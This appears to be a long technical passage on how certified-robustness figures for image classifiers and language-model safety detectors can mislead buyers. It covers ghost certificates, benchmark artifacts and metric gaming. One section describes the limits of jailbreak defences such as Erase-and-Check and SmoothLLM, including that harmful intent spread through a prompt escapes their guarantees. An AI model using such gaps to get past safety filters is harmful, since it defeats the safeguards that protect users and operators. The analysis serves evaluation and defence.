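A vendor can also raise the radius without changing the classifier. Suppose a product shrinks a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. Averaging 49 values reduces the l2 size of any change by a factor of at least 7, so a certified radius of 0.5 on the small image guarantees a radius of 3.5 on the large one. Both figures are correct and describe the same protection. A buyer comparing products has to state whether the radius applies to the camera's image or to the network's input.

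### When people see a different object

If the permitted changes can turn a picture into something else, a model that keeps its answer after such a change is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and researchers had published certificates for an l∞ radius of 0.4. At that radius an attacker can lighten the black background to 0.4 and darken the white stroke to 0.6, and at a radius of 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

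The researchers looked for images inside the ball that people would read as a different digit. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used that digit to alter the test image within the limit. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The labellers were reliable, since they all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images.

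At radius 0.4, people saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers then tested a published model with a proved certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. As expected from its certificates, the model gave the original digit for 96% of the automated images, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The proofs were all valid, but they guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer, even when it should have changed that answer because people saw a new digit.

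The 12% comes from images designed to cross from one digit to another, so it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy on images a customer would send. It does limit what a good classifier could score. If 88% of test images have a version inside the ball that people read as another digit, a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer inside the ball for those images. It could earn certificates on only about 12% of the test set, give or take nine points for a sample of 50. Ranked by certified accuracy at 0.4, it would place far below the model that scored 87%.

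A simpler case shows that a larger radius is not always better. Suppose a machine should pass metal sheets that are at least 10 mm thick, and one sheet measures 10.3 mm. The correct rule changes its answer once the reading falls by more than 0.3 mm, so its certified radius on this sheet is 0.3. A model with a certified radius of 0.5 on the same sheet must also pass a sheet that measures 9.8 mm. A larger radius means more resistance to measurement error only up to 0.3. Beyond that, the model is certain to pass some sheets that are too thin, yet a ranking by average certified radius would place it above the correct rule.

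Ordinary test sets seldom expose the problem because they lack unusual inputs. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so a network can use clues that would fail elsewhere. People don't recognise an eight by its brightness, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps to identify one in MNIST and that changes of 0.4 don't disturb this clue.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an easy way to get this kind of robustness, which is to round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most changes smaller than 0.5 then disappear. But rounding can also make an image that people read as a one identical to an image they read as a four, and then no classifier can tell them apart. One published model that rounds its inputs had an empirical robust accuracy of 60%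 at radius 0.4. In the 2020 experiment, on the automated images at that radius in which people saw a new digit, this model agreed with them 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius used in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so the effect begins well before the ball is wide enough to contain many different digits. These networks were not certified, but certified training is meant to produce the same stability.

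Photographs are less exposed to this problem at the radii researchers certify today. In two ImageNet examples from the same paper, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Smoothing experiments usually report radii between 0.5 and 3.0. Under the l∞ norm, a change of 16/255, double the largest radius in common use, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

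A certified radius can be large enough to cover a real change in a small object. If the lamp of a distant traffic light fills 2 by 2 pixels, turning it from pure red to pure green changes two of the three colour values in each pixel by their full range of 1, an l2 distance of √8, or about 2.8. A classifier with a certified radius of 3.0 on that image must give the same answer for red and green. If vendors competed on radius, certified radii would cover such changes in more and more images.

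A lopsided test set creates a similar problem at every radius, even though certified accuracy counts only correct answers. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, note that if 95% of the images are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust. Its certified accuracy would be 95% at any radius. A factory inspection system could get the same score by approving every part if 95% of the test parts were sound. A buyer can prevent this by requiring a separate certified accuracy for each class.

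### Certificates for wrong answers

Evaluators compute certified accuracy on test images whose correct labels they know. Once a product is in use, the correct label is unknown, and the system can certify only that inputs close to the one it received would get the same answer. If an attacker has already altered that input, the certificate covers inputs close to the altered version.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that they received a wrong label together with a certificate. They changed each image by more than the certified radius, mainly through smooth lightening and darkening that left the subject recognisable, and searched for versions whose neighbouring images also received the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels (for example, 0.65 compared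 with 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On ImageNet, their average radius was only slightly larger at σ = 0.25 (0.31 compared with 0.30) and much smaller at σ = 0.5 (0.38 compared with 0.61).

They had similar success against networks trained with a refinement of interval bounds. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, the eight larger networks on average correctly classified and certified about 29% of natural images, and misclassified but still certified about 33% of attacked ones. A certificate alone would not have helped a user tell the two groups apart.

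A later paper, *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, attacked several kinds of smoothed classifier on ImageNet with much smaller alterations. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The 2020 attack moved it an l2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class, while the newer attack moved it a distance of 4 and obtained 1.23. People shown pairs of altered images chose the newer attack's image as the more natural 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. The attacks assume full knowledge of the model, which an outsider may not have.

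None of these results contradicts a certified accuracy, because the altered picture always lies outside the ball around the original. But they show that a buyer can't treat a large certified radius as evidence that an answer is correct. Although large radii and correct answers may well go together on untouched images, an attacker can produce a large radius for a wrong answer. A product that automatically opens a gate or approves a payment whenever the radius exceeds a cut-off would be dangerous.

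*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that calling certification methods robust to adversarial examples can give inexperienced users a false sense of security, since an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where searching for an adversarial example is pointless, namely within the certified radius. In the paper's experiments, an attack that used certificates found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. A vendor that displays the certified radius of every decision may be giving attackers useful information.

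### Very small and artificial sets

Some threat models cover a realistic kind of change but only at an unrealistically small size. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition, concerns robots that must recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while their camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements it covers. The first is about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

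The benchmark's designers generate the views a camera would have during a tiny movement and record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes. The verifier then has to prove that the answer stays the same for every combination of pixel values within those limits. Many of these combinations are images that no camera movement could produce, so the proof is harder than it needs to be, even for a movement this small.

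A user could in principle join small proofs together. Each proof covers 0.02 mm, from 0.01 mm behind the starting point to 0.01 mm in front of it, so covering 1 cm along the same line would take 500 proofs for a single scene. If the camera could also turn, the user would need a set of proofs for each small range of angles.

These sizes are reasonable in a competition, where the organisers need problems that current software can attempt within a time limit, but they would be misleading in an advertisement. A MetaRoom result could truthfully be described as "certified against camera movement", but a warehouse manager would probably assume that this covers the jolt when a robot crosses a joint in the floor.

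Another benchmark in the same competition uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its test cases allow changes to one pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A vendor that reported the share of cases it had proved would be giving equal weight to guarantees of very different worth.

The artificial part of safeNLP is the space in which the verifier works. The benchmark covers two classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that deals with medical queries. Its designers generated variants of each relevant sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, converted the variants into lists of numbers called embeddings. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all of a sentence's variants in a 30-dimensional embedding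 space, and the verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

The box only approximates "every way of asking the same question". A rephrasing that nobody generated may have an embedding outside the box, so the proof does not cover it. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, or a sentence with a different meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong. The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT, so an attacker who found a harmless-looking sentence with an unexpected embedding would not have to defeat the verified classifier.

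If a vendor reported that its chatbot provably recognises questions about whether it is human, a buyer would need to know how the vendor generated the variants of those questions. A vendor that generated only a few mild variants would have smaller boxes to verify, which would make the proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier research groups built their verification pipelines in different ways, which made their results hard to compare.

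### Language models

A chatbot reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so researchers usually measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes. Much recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce content that its safety training would normally make it refuse.

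Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify safety detectors, which read a request and decide whether it is harmful. Their method adapts randomized smoothing to text. In one version, the system makes many copies of the request, hides each token with probability β, and runs the detector on every copy. Let p be the share of copies of the original request that the detector flags. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the system hides all of the replacements with probability β^d, and in those copies the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The share of copies flagged after the attack is therefore at least

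p − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the detector flags every copy of the original request, so p = 1, and the system blocks a request when it flags at least half the copies. If the system hides 90% of the tokens, β^d is 0.53 for six replacements and 0.48 for seven, so the certificate covers six replacements. If it hides half the tokens, the certificate covers one replacement. A larger radius therefore requires the detector to classify requests with most of their tokens missing.

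The operator can also raise the radius by blocking a request when the detector flags as few as a tenth of its copies. With 90% of tokens hidden, the certificate would then cover 21 replacements, but the system would probably block many more harmless requests. A detector that flagged everything would have an unlimited radius on a test set of harmful requests. A detector's certified radius is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know its false alarm rate.

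Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 token replacements anywhere in the request. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B to an average of 6.41 replacements when the attacker could change only a set region at the end. But an attacker with 20 tokens can change what a request means. The researchers note that someone could append an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, and that a detector might then reasonably treat the whole request as harmless. As with the altered digits, a correct detector may have to change its answer under an attack of that length.

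In the same study, a strong attack with 20-token suffixes reduced most non-randomised defences to nearly 0% robustness but left several randomised ones above 60%. The researchers attribute much of that difference to the attack, whose search works poorly under random noise, and expect the randomised defences' true robustness to be quite low. A vendor could quote the high robustness measured under attack beside the certificate as if each supported the other, although the certificate covers only a few tokens.

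A certificate against word replacements may not cover other edits. If distance means the number of positions at which two texts differ, adding one word at the start shifts every later word by one place and can count as changing nearly the whole text. A certificate for two replacements would then not cover a single insertion. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies token replacements in the user's query and keeps the operator's instructions and the chat template fixed. This threat model fits an attacker who can only type into the chat box. A buyer whose system also inserts web pages or emails into the conversation would have to ask whether an attacker can change those too.

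Other guarantees cover text added to the end of a request. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one at a time from the end, up to a chosen limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the limit, one of those versions is the original harmful request, so the method detects it at least as reliably as the filter would without the suffix. The proof is simple and correct, but the protection can be no better than the filter.

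SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of a request and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters change. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots how the guaranteed rate of successful defence rises with the number of copies and the share of characters changed. The guaranteed rate also depends on how fragile the attack is, which the defender doesn't control.

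*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls this a gap between theory and empirical reality, and replaces the fixed number of characters with a probability estimated from attack results. The new version is more believable, but it loses some of a certificate's appeal because its limits come from attacks already tried on models of 7 billion parameters. The paper acknowledges that the estimates may not hold for other combinations of attacks and models. A new attack could therefore make the guarantee inapplicable even if the proof is correct.

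*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited both methods on six openly available models and found that the methods' guarantees do not apply when the harmful intent is spread throughout the prompt instead of contained in a removable suffix.

Some descriptions of these defences use much broader terms than a count of tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents its method as a guaranteed defence for any large language model, including closed ones. Researchers in the field will look for the theorem's conditions, but a purchasing officer who reads "guaranteed jailbreaking defense" in a brochure may not know that the guarantee has conditions.

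Researchers have also tried perturbation sets closer to how people use language. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) aims its certificates at small changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym. This avoids certifying that a model's output will stay the same when the meaning changes, as long as the synonyms are interchangeable in the sentence. "Discharge" can mean release from hospital or a symptom, so a medical buyer would want to see the synonym list.

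*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certification against random changes to a prompt. The title makes clear that no attacker is involved, but an advertisement that shortens the claim might not. Suppose one rewording in a thousand makes a model fail. A customer who phrases a question at random will get a reliable answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who tries 5,000 random rewordings has a better than 99% chance of finding a failure, and one who searches intelligently will need fewer.

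### The case for simple norms

Researchers know about most of these problems and have good reasons to keep using norms. When two groups certify the same test images at the same l∞ radius, anyone can compare their results, and neither group has to decide what counts as a realistic attack. Verifiers can also handle boxes and balls easily. A common target has let the field measure progress for years. Jacobsen and colleagues, who showed how robustness to norm-bounded changes can make a classifier worse, still call norm-based robustness "a useful benchmark task".

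Almost any realistic threat also includes a small ball of perturbations. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign, or a camera that produces noise, can usually also change pixel values by 1/255. A model whose answer changes under such small perturbations can't be robust to a larger set that contains them, so robustness in a small ball is necessary for the broader robustness that buyers want. A missing certificate alone doesn't show that a model lacks robustness in the small ball.

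It is hard to replace norms with a measure closer to human perception. Tramèr and colleagues proved that an ideal measure of distance, one that always places two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Every distance computable today therefore fails to some extent, as norms do, to match human judgement.

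Norm balls have partial alternatives. Researchers can certify some image classifiers against rotation, blur and changes in brightness or contrast. Pal and colleagues derive certified regions from the structure of the training data instead of a norm. In their experiments on handwritten digits, their method and randomized smoothing each certified some changes that the other missed. Their regions may describe the model's protection better than a ball does, but they have many flat sides whose positions depend on the training examples, so a vendor could not summarise one as a single radius.

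The argument for using norms is strongest for a pass mark at a small, fixed radius. At that size, people still see the same object, robustness within the ball is necessary, and every vendor faces the same test. The argument is much weaker for rewarding ever larger radii. A larger ball is more likely to contain images that people would read as a different digit or traffic signal, so a buyer learns less from a higher score.

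### Threat models set by the buyer

A buyer can base a threat model on how it uses the product instead of accepting the seller's. There is no known tender that does this. The closest evidence is the set of properties that companies and engineers have submitted to the competition for verifiers, which Ladner and colleagues describe.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, submitted networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining working life. Some of the properties it specified are ordinary robustness conditions that allow sensor readings to change by 5% to 40%. Others come from engineering knowledge. One kind requires the estimate to move consistently in one direction as certain readings change, and another requires it to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges. A maintenance manager could judge whether these requirements are sensible without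 knowing what a mathematical norm is.

The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 45 small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft at risk of collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and the benchmark's ten properties cover ranges of those inputs. An aviation specialist can choose such ranges directly. For a photograph with 150,528 values, nobody could write down a useful range for each one, which is one reason image researchers use a ball around an example instead.

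Convenience can influence how a property is specified even when it is based on an application. One benchmark uses a network that predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the verifier has to show that when demand changes, the predictions violate physical limits on power and voltage by no more than a permitted amount. According to Ladner and colleagues, the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The designers also adjusted the size of the changes and the permitted violation according to whether a simple attack could easily find a failure. That makes sense for a test of verifiers, but a grid operator would have to base both figures on its own demand records and equipment limits.

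For the robot camera, a buyer could start by measuring how far it moves in normal work. Suppose it shifts by up to 2 mm and turns by up to half a degree. These movements are 200 and 2,000 times larger than those in the MetaRoom examples. The buyer would then check that staff can still recognise the object in the most extreme images these limits allow, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits. The specification would also state whether the limits apply to the image before or after resizing, and require a result for each class of object.

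Current verifiers might be unable to prove anything at that size. The buyer would then have a certified accuracy near zero, which looks worse than a competitor's 90% at a hundredth of a millimetre but is more useful, because the buyer would learn that no proof is available for the conditions in the warehouse and that the decision has to depend on physical tests. A buyer who shrank the threat model until the proofs succeeded would, like the seller, have a score that doesn't cover those conditions.

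Setting a separate threat model for each buyer costs money and takes expertise that many buyers lack. Vendors would have to produce new proofs for each customer, and results for one customer might mean little to another. Buyers with similar needs could share the work. A group of hospitals, for instance, could agree on the range of scanner settings and patient positions that a diagnostic product must handle, and every vendor in that market would then report scores for that range. The hospitals couldn't compare these scores with those from other industries, but they rarely need to.

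A shared threat model also gives vendors a fixed target to train for. That is acceptable when the threat model's perturbation set covers what happens in use, since training for it then improves the product where the customer needs it. Buyers would still have to revise the set as equipment and attacks change, and settle each version before they see the bids. Vendors will know more than buyers about what verifiers can prove, and they have an incentive to suggest sets on which their own products score well.

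## Summary statistics and computing budgets

After a buyer fixes the threat model, a seller still has to summarize thousands of certificates in one figure for a bid. Certified accuracy counts the inputs whose certified radius reaches a chosen size. To avoid choosing a size, the seller can report the average certified radius (ACR) over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Researchers working on randomized smoothing have used ACR since 2020 to compare training methods.

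Average certified radius (ACR) is the area under the curve of certified accuracy plotted against radius. A model that certifies half its inputs to a radius of 2 and the rest not at all therefore has the same ACR as one that certifies all of them to a radius of 1. A buyer who needs protection at radius 0.5 would get a certified accuracy of 50% from the first model and 100% from the second.

### A constant classifier with a high score

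Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input can reach any ACR, however large, if the evaluator takes enough noisy copies of each input. The proof is short. In a test set with K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the inputs, and a classifier that always names that class is right on all of them. Noise never changes its answer, so all N noisy copies agree. If the evaluator accepts a chance α of error, the lowest p_A compatible with N unanimous votes is α^(1/N), and the smoothing formula gives

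ACR ≥ (σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of copies, though. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, it needs about 218,000 copies of each input to reach an ACR of 2, and about 7 billion to reach 3. On CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, the usual 100,000 copies would give it an ACR of 0.38 at σ = 1, less than half of what the best training methods achieve, so nobody could top a CIFAR-10 ranking this way. The risk is much greater with few classes or a lopsided test set. If 95% of the parts in the test set are sound, the factory system that approves everything would have an ACR of about 3.6σ, close to the maximum of 3.8σ.

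The number of noisy copies can also change which of two models scores higher. In an example from the same paper, the test set has two equally common classes, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. The constant classifier is right on half the inputs. The other model is right on every input, but it classifies only 90% of the noisy copies correctly.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every input |
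|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

The last row extends the calculation to the usual budget. With 50 copies, the constant classifier's unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.871 on p_A, and so a radius of 1.13 on half the inputs and zero on the others. Its competitor's vote of 45 out of 50 gives a lower bound of only 0.707, and so a radius of 0.544 on every input. More copies bring the competitor's bound closer to 0.9, but its radius can never exceed 1.28, whereas the constant classifier's radius keeps growing. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average radius. At a radius of 0.5, however, its certified accuracy is 50% in every row, compared with 100% for the competitor.

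### Why easy inputs count for more

The certified radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. At the usual budget, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 adds the same 0.7σ, because an input with p_A below one half has no certified radius. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.49 therefore adds nothing. A developer can gain as much ACR by correcting the network's answer on 9 of every 1,000 noisy copies of an easy image as by correcting 760 of every 1,000 copies of a hard one.

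Developers will not necessarily neglect hard images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the last few votes on an easy image could take more work to win than the first several hundred on a hard one, so they examined what researchers had done while ACR was the usual measure.

### How research followed the metric

A survey of papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 found 13 that proposed general methods for randomized smoothing and used the standard certification procedure. Ten of these customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported average certified radius (ACR), and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius, so their claims depended on ACR.

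They then measured how strongly easy and hard images influenced training on CIFAR-10, using the size of the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network. Easy images were those with p_A above one half. In the simplest method, which just adds noise to the training images, an easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one. The ratio was 4.28 in CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR, and 0.78 to 1.00 in three other methods, though not in the order of their ACRs. Five methods are too few to establish a close relationship, but all four newer methods gave easy images relatively more influence than the simplest one did.

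The resulting networks were better at large radii and worse at small ones. At σ = 0.5, the simplest method had an ACR of 0.562 and CAT-RS had 0.757. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 9.4% to 27.1%, but the share of images classified correctly without an attack fell from 68.7% to 62.3%. A face recognition system with the same tradeoff could have an excellent ACR and still consistently fail on some people's faces.

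Nothing suggests that the researchers were trying to game the metric. They could not train on ACR directly because it is computed by counting votes. Instead, they trained on substitutes and judged the result by its ACR. A method that gave up accuracy on hard images looked like progress, and other groups built on it. Vendors competing for contracts would have the same incentive and more money at stake.

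Sun and colleagues also tried to raise ACR deliberately by making three changes to the simplest method. Partway through training, they discarded the images that were hardest for the network to classify, keeping 91%, 80% and 58% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They showed the network easy images more often, and they searched for noise patterns that still made it misclassify those images. On CIFAR-10, their ACR beat the previous best at all three noise levels: 0.564 against 0.562, 0.760 against 0.757, and 0.844 against 0.815. Only the result at σ = 1.0 is a clear improvement, and the lead at σ = 0.25 is smaller than the variation between their own training runs. On ImageNet they set no record but reproduced 85% to 97% of the gains from earlier methods.

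At σ = 0.5, discarding hard training images alone raised ACR and left accuracy on unaltered images at about 68%, a smaller loss than one might expect. The search for noise patterns reduced accuracy more, and with all three changes it fell to 59.3%. A buyer who asked only whether a vendor had discarded hard training images could therefore miss the larger cause of the loss.

### Replacing the average

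For comparisons at a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend certified accuracy at a range of radii, taking the best result at each radius from models with different noise levels. This suits research on training methods but not purchasing decisions, because a customer receives one model with one noise level and could not get all the advertised results from it.

Their other proposal, which is more useful to a buyer, is to publish the distribution of p_A for the correct class over the test set, measured with a large number of copies such as 100,000. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy at another budget without running the model again. Suppose a customer can run only 100 copies per image, accepts a 1% chance of error and needs a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0. An image then needs a p_A of at least 0.81. In the network trained to maximise ACR, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images reach that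 level, so the customer should expect a certified accuracy of about that figure, compared with the published 36.5% at the full budget.

No fixed conversion factor could replace this calculation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how ACR falls when the evaluator takes fewer samples. It notes that the distribution of p_A depends on the model and the dataset and does not seem to follow any well-known form.

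In practice, the distribution often does not give a clear ranking of models. One model is better than another at every budget only if it has more images above every level of p_A from 0.5 to 1. The simplest training method did best between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, and the newer methods did best near 1. At σ = 0.5 and below p_A = 0.75, the network with the record ACR did worst of all those tested. A purchasing officer who wants a ranking would first have to decide which radius matters. The method also treats the measured distribution as exact, which is reasonable with 100,000 copies but not with a few hundred.

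### Computing time and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids the problems of averaging, but it still depends on how much computing the evaluator uses. For smoothing, the effect is small when the radius is well below the largest that can be certified. Most researchers use 100,000 noisy copies of each image, but Jung and Szyller used 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in some experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. At their noise level of σ = 0.25, an image certified at a radius of 0.25 needs about 84.5% of the votes with 100,000 copies, 85% with 10,000 and 88% with 1,000. Cutting the copies from 100,000 to 1,000 has a much larger effect on the largest radius that can be certified, which falls from 0.95 to 0.62.

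A benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition shows how many images a complete verifier can leave undecided when time runs out, and what certified training can currently achieve. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designer trained six image classifiers with a leading certified training method, then ran the strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, and the wide networks have the same design as the standard ones but more units per layer.

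| Test set and l∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
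| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Kaulen and colleagues report a slightly higher certified accuracy of 30.67% on TinyImageNet, and 94.00% on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. They also found that progress on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 has stalled. The simplest form of interval training, introduced in 2018, reaches about 35%, and so do its successors.

A ranking of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 would put the standard one almost six points ahead of the wide one. But subtracting the certified and undecided images from those classified correctly leaves about 10.9% of the test set for the standard network and 10.8% for the wide one, presumably the images on which the verifier found an adversarial example. The two networks are about equally vulnerable as far as anyone has shown, and the wide one scores lower because the verifier ran out of time on more than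 twice as many images.

More computing could reverse the order of the two networks. If it proved the same share of undecided images robust in both, the wide network would overtake once that share passed 74%. That would be hard to reach, because these are the hardest cases and some of them probably have adversarial examples that nobody has found. Extra time alone may not be enough. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the set of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. A better verifier seems more likely than a longer time limit to change the order, although Kaulen and colleagues also warn that short limits may favour smaller networks.

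The choice of verifier matters a great deal on difficult cases. The competition used 60 test cases from these six networks, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27, the runner-up proved 22, and others proved 16, 6 or none. Because this sample was chosen for difficulty, it exaggerates the effect on an ordinary test set, but the effect there can still be large. One published CIFAR-10 model gained almost 12 points from complete verification at 2/255, while its counterpart at 8/255, trained with the same method, gained less than one point (from 34.64% to 35.44%).

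A fast verifier can even rank models very differently from a complete one. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the best configurations of one training method by certified accuracy, once with each kind of verifier. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.98 at a radius of 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. The configurations had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them, but competing bids may be just as close.

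A vendor can legitimately raise its score by paying for more verification, since every additional proof is true and brings the score closer to the network's real robustness. But the product is no safer than before, and a competitor with an equally robust product and less money will have a lower score. Verification can take a lot of computing time. The six networks had 2,994 timeouts in total, which at 1,000 seconds each used nearly 35 days of computing without producing an answer. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, certifying the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took about ten times as long as training it.

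Money spent on tuning changes the product. The best published result for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, was 57.11% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 67.60% ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues raised these to 60.94% and 76.33% after 300 training trials with different settings. Part of any such gain is luck, because they trained each configuration only once during the search and kept the best. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was up to half a percentage point, so they treat smaller differences as insignificant, and buyers comparing bids should too.

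### What "certified" can mean

Two vendors can report the same certified accuracy at the same radius but offer different kinds of guarantee. A deterministic certificate, such as one from interval bounds or branch and bound, holds without exception if the verifier is sound.

Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, at most α. At the usual α of 0.001, an evaluator who issues 10,000 certificates should expect up to ten errors. A certificate is wrong if its radius is larger than the votes would justify if the evaluator could count all possible noisy copies. Often the radius will be only slightly too large, and there may be no adversarial example within it.

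A vendor could reduce the risk by setting α to one in ten million for each image, which would give 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct. For an image whose top class receives 99% of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, this stricter setting lowers the certified radius only from 1.15 to 1.13.

A looser α increases the certified radius more when the sample is small. With 100 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.75 at α = 0.001 and 0.94 at α = 0.05. A vendor could also certify each image 20 times with fresh noise and publish the largest radius. Each run would meet the 0.1% error limit, but the chance of an error in the published figure could be almost 2% per image. A buyer can prevent this by having an outside evaluator run the test once.

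Honest researchers make mistakes with α too. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) discusses a formula that gives larger radii by using the vote shares of the two leading classes instead of just the winner's. The evaluator then has to estimate several shares at once, and each estimate can go wrong. A safe approach divides α by the number of classes, which on ImageNet limits the chance of error to one in a million for each class. Two earlier papers divided the risk incorrectly, and the 2025 paper gives a counterexample showing that their stated confidence does not follow. A buyer reading either one would have seen a normal-looking confidence level. The 2025 paper proposes grouping unlikely classes together so that there are fewer shares to estimate.

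Marginal guarantees are weaker still, because they limit the error rate only on average over many inputs. They are faster to compute than smoothing certificates, which require thousands of runs of the network for each certified input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a quick check that they calibrate on a sample of typical inputs. The check makes an error when it approves a manipulated input whose prediction has changed, and they guarantee that the average rate of such errors is at most α. They state that this guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or subgroup, and that the rate can exceed α for a given calibration sample.

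In the ImageNet experiment, with α at 5% and an l2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images using 2,000 runs per image. A combined system that tried the quick check first, and used smoothing only if the check rejected the image, certified 72.35% with fewer than half as many runs. The additional 2.29% of images passed the quick check but would have failed the full procedure. A ranking by share certified would therefore put the combined system first, even though its guarantee is weaker. Both percentages also include misclassified images. Only 56.08% of images were both certified by smoothing and classified correctly, so a vendor who quoted the "certified ratio" beside a competitor's certified accuracy would gain 14 points from the choice of definition.

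*RRISE* (2026) also avoids sampling for each input. It trains an estimator of the vote shares and calibrates it on separate data to give cautious radii. As networks grow, such shortcuts will become more attractive, and more products may carry these guarantees.

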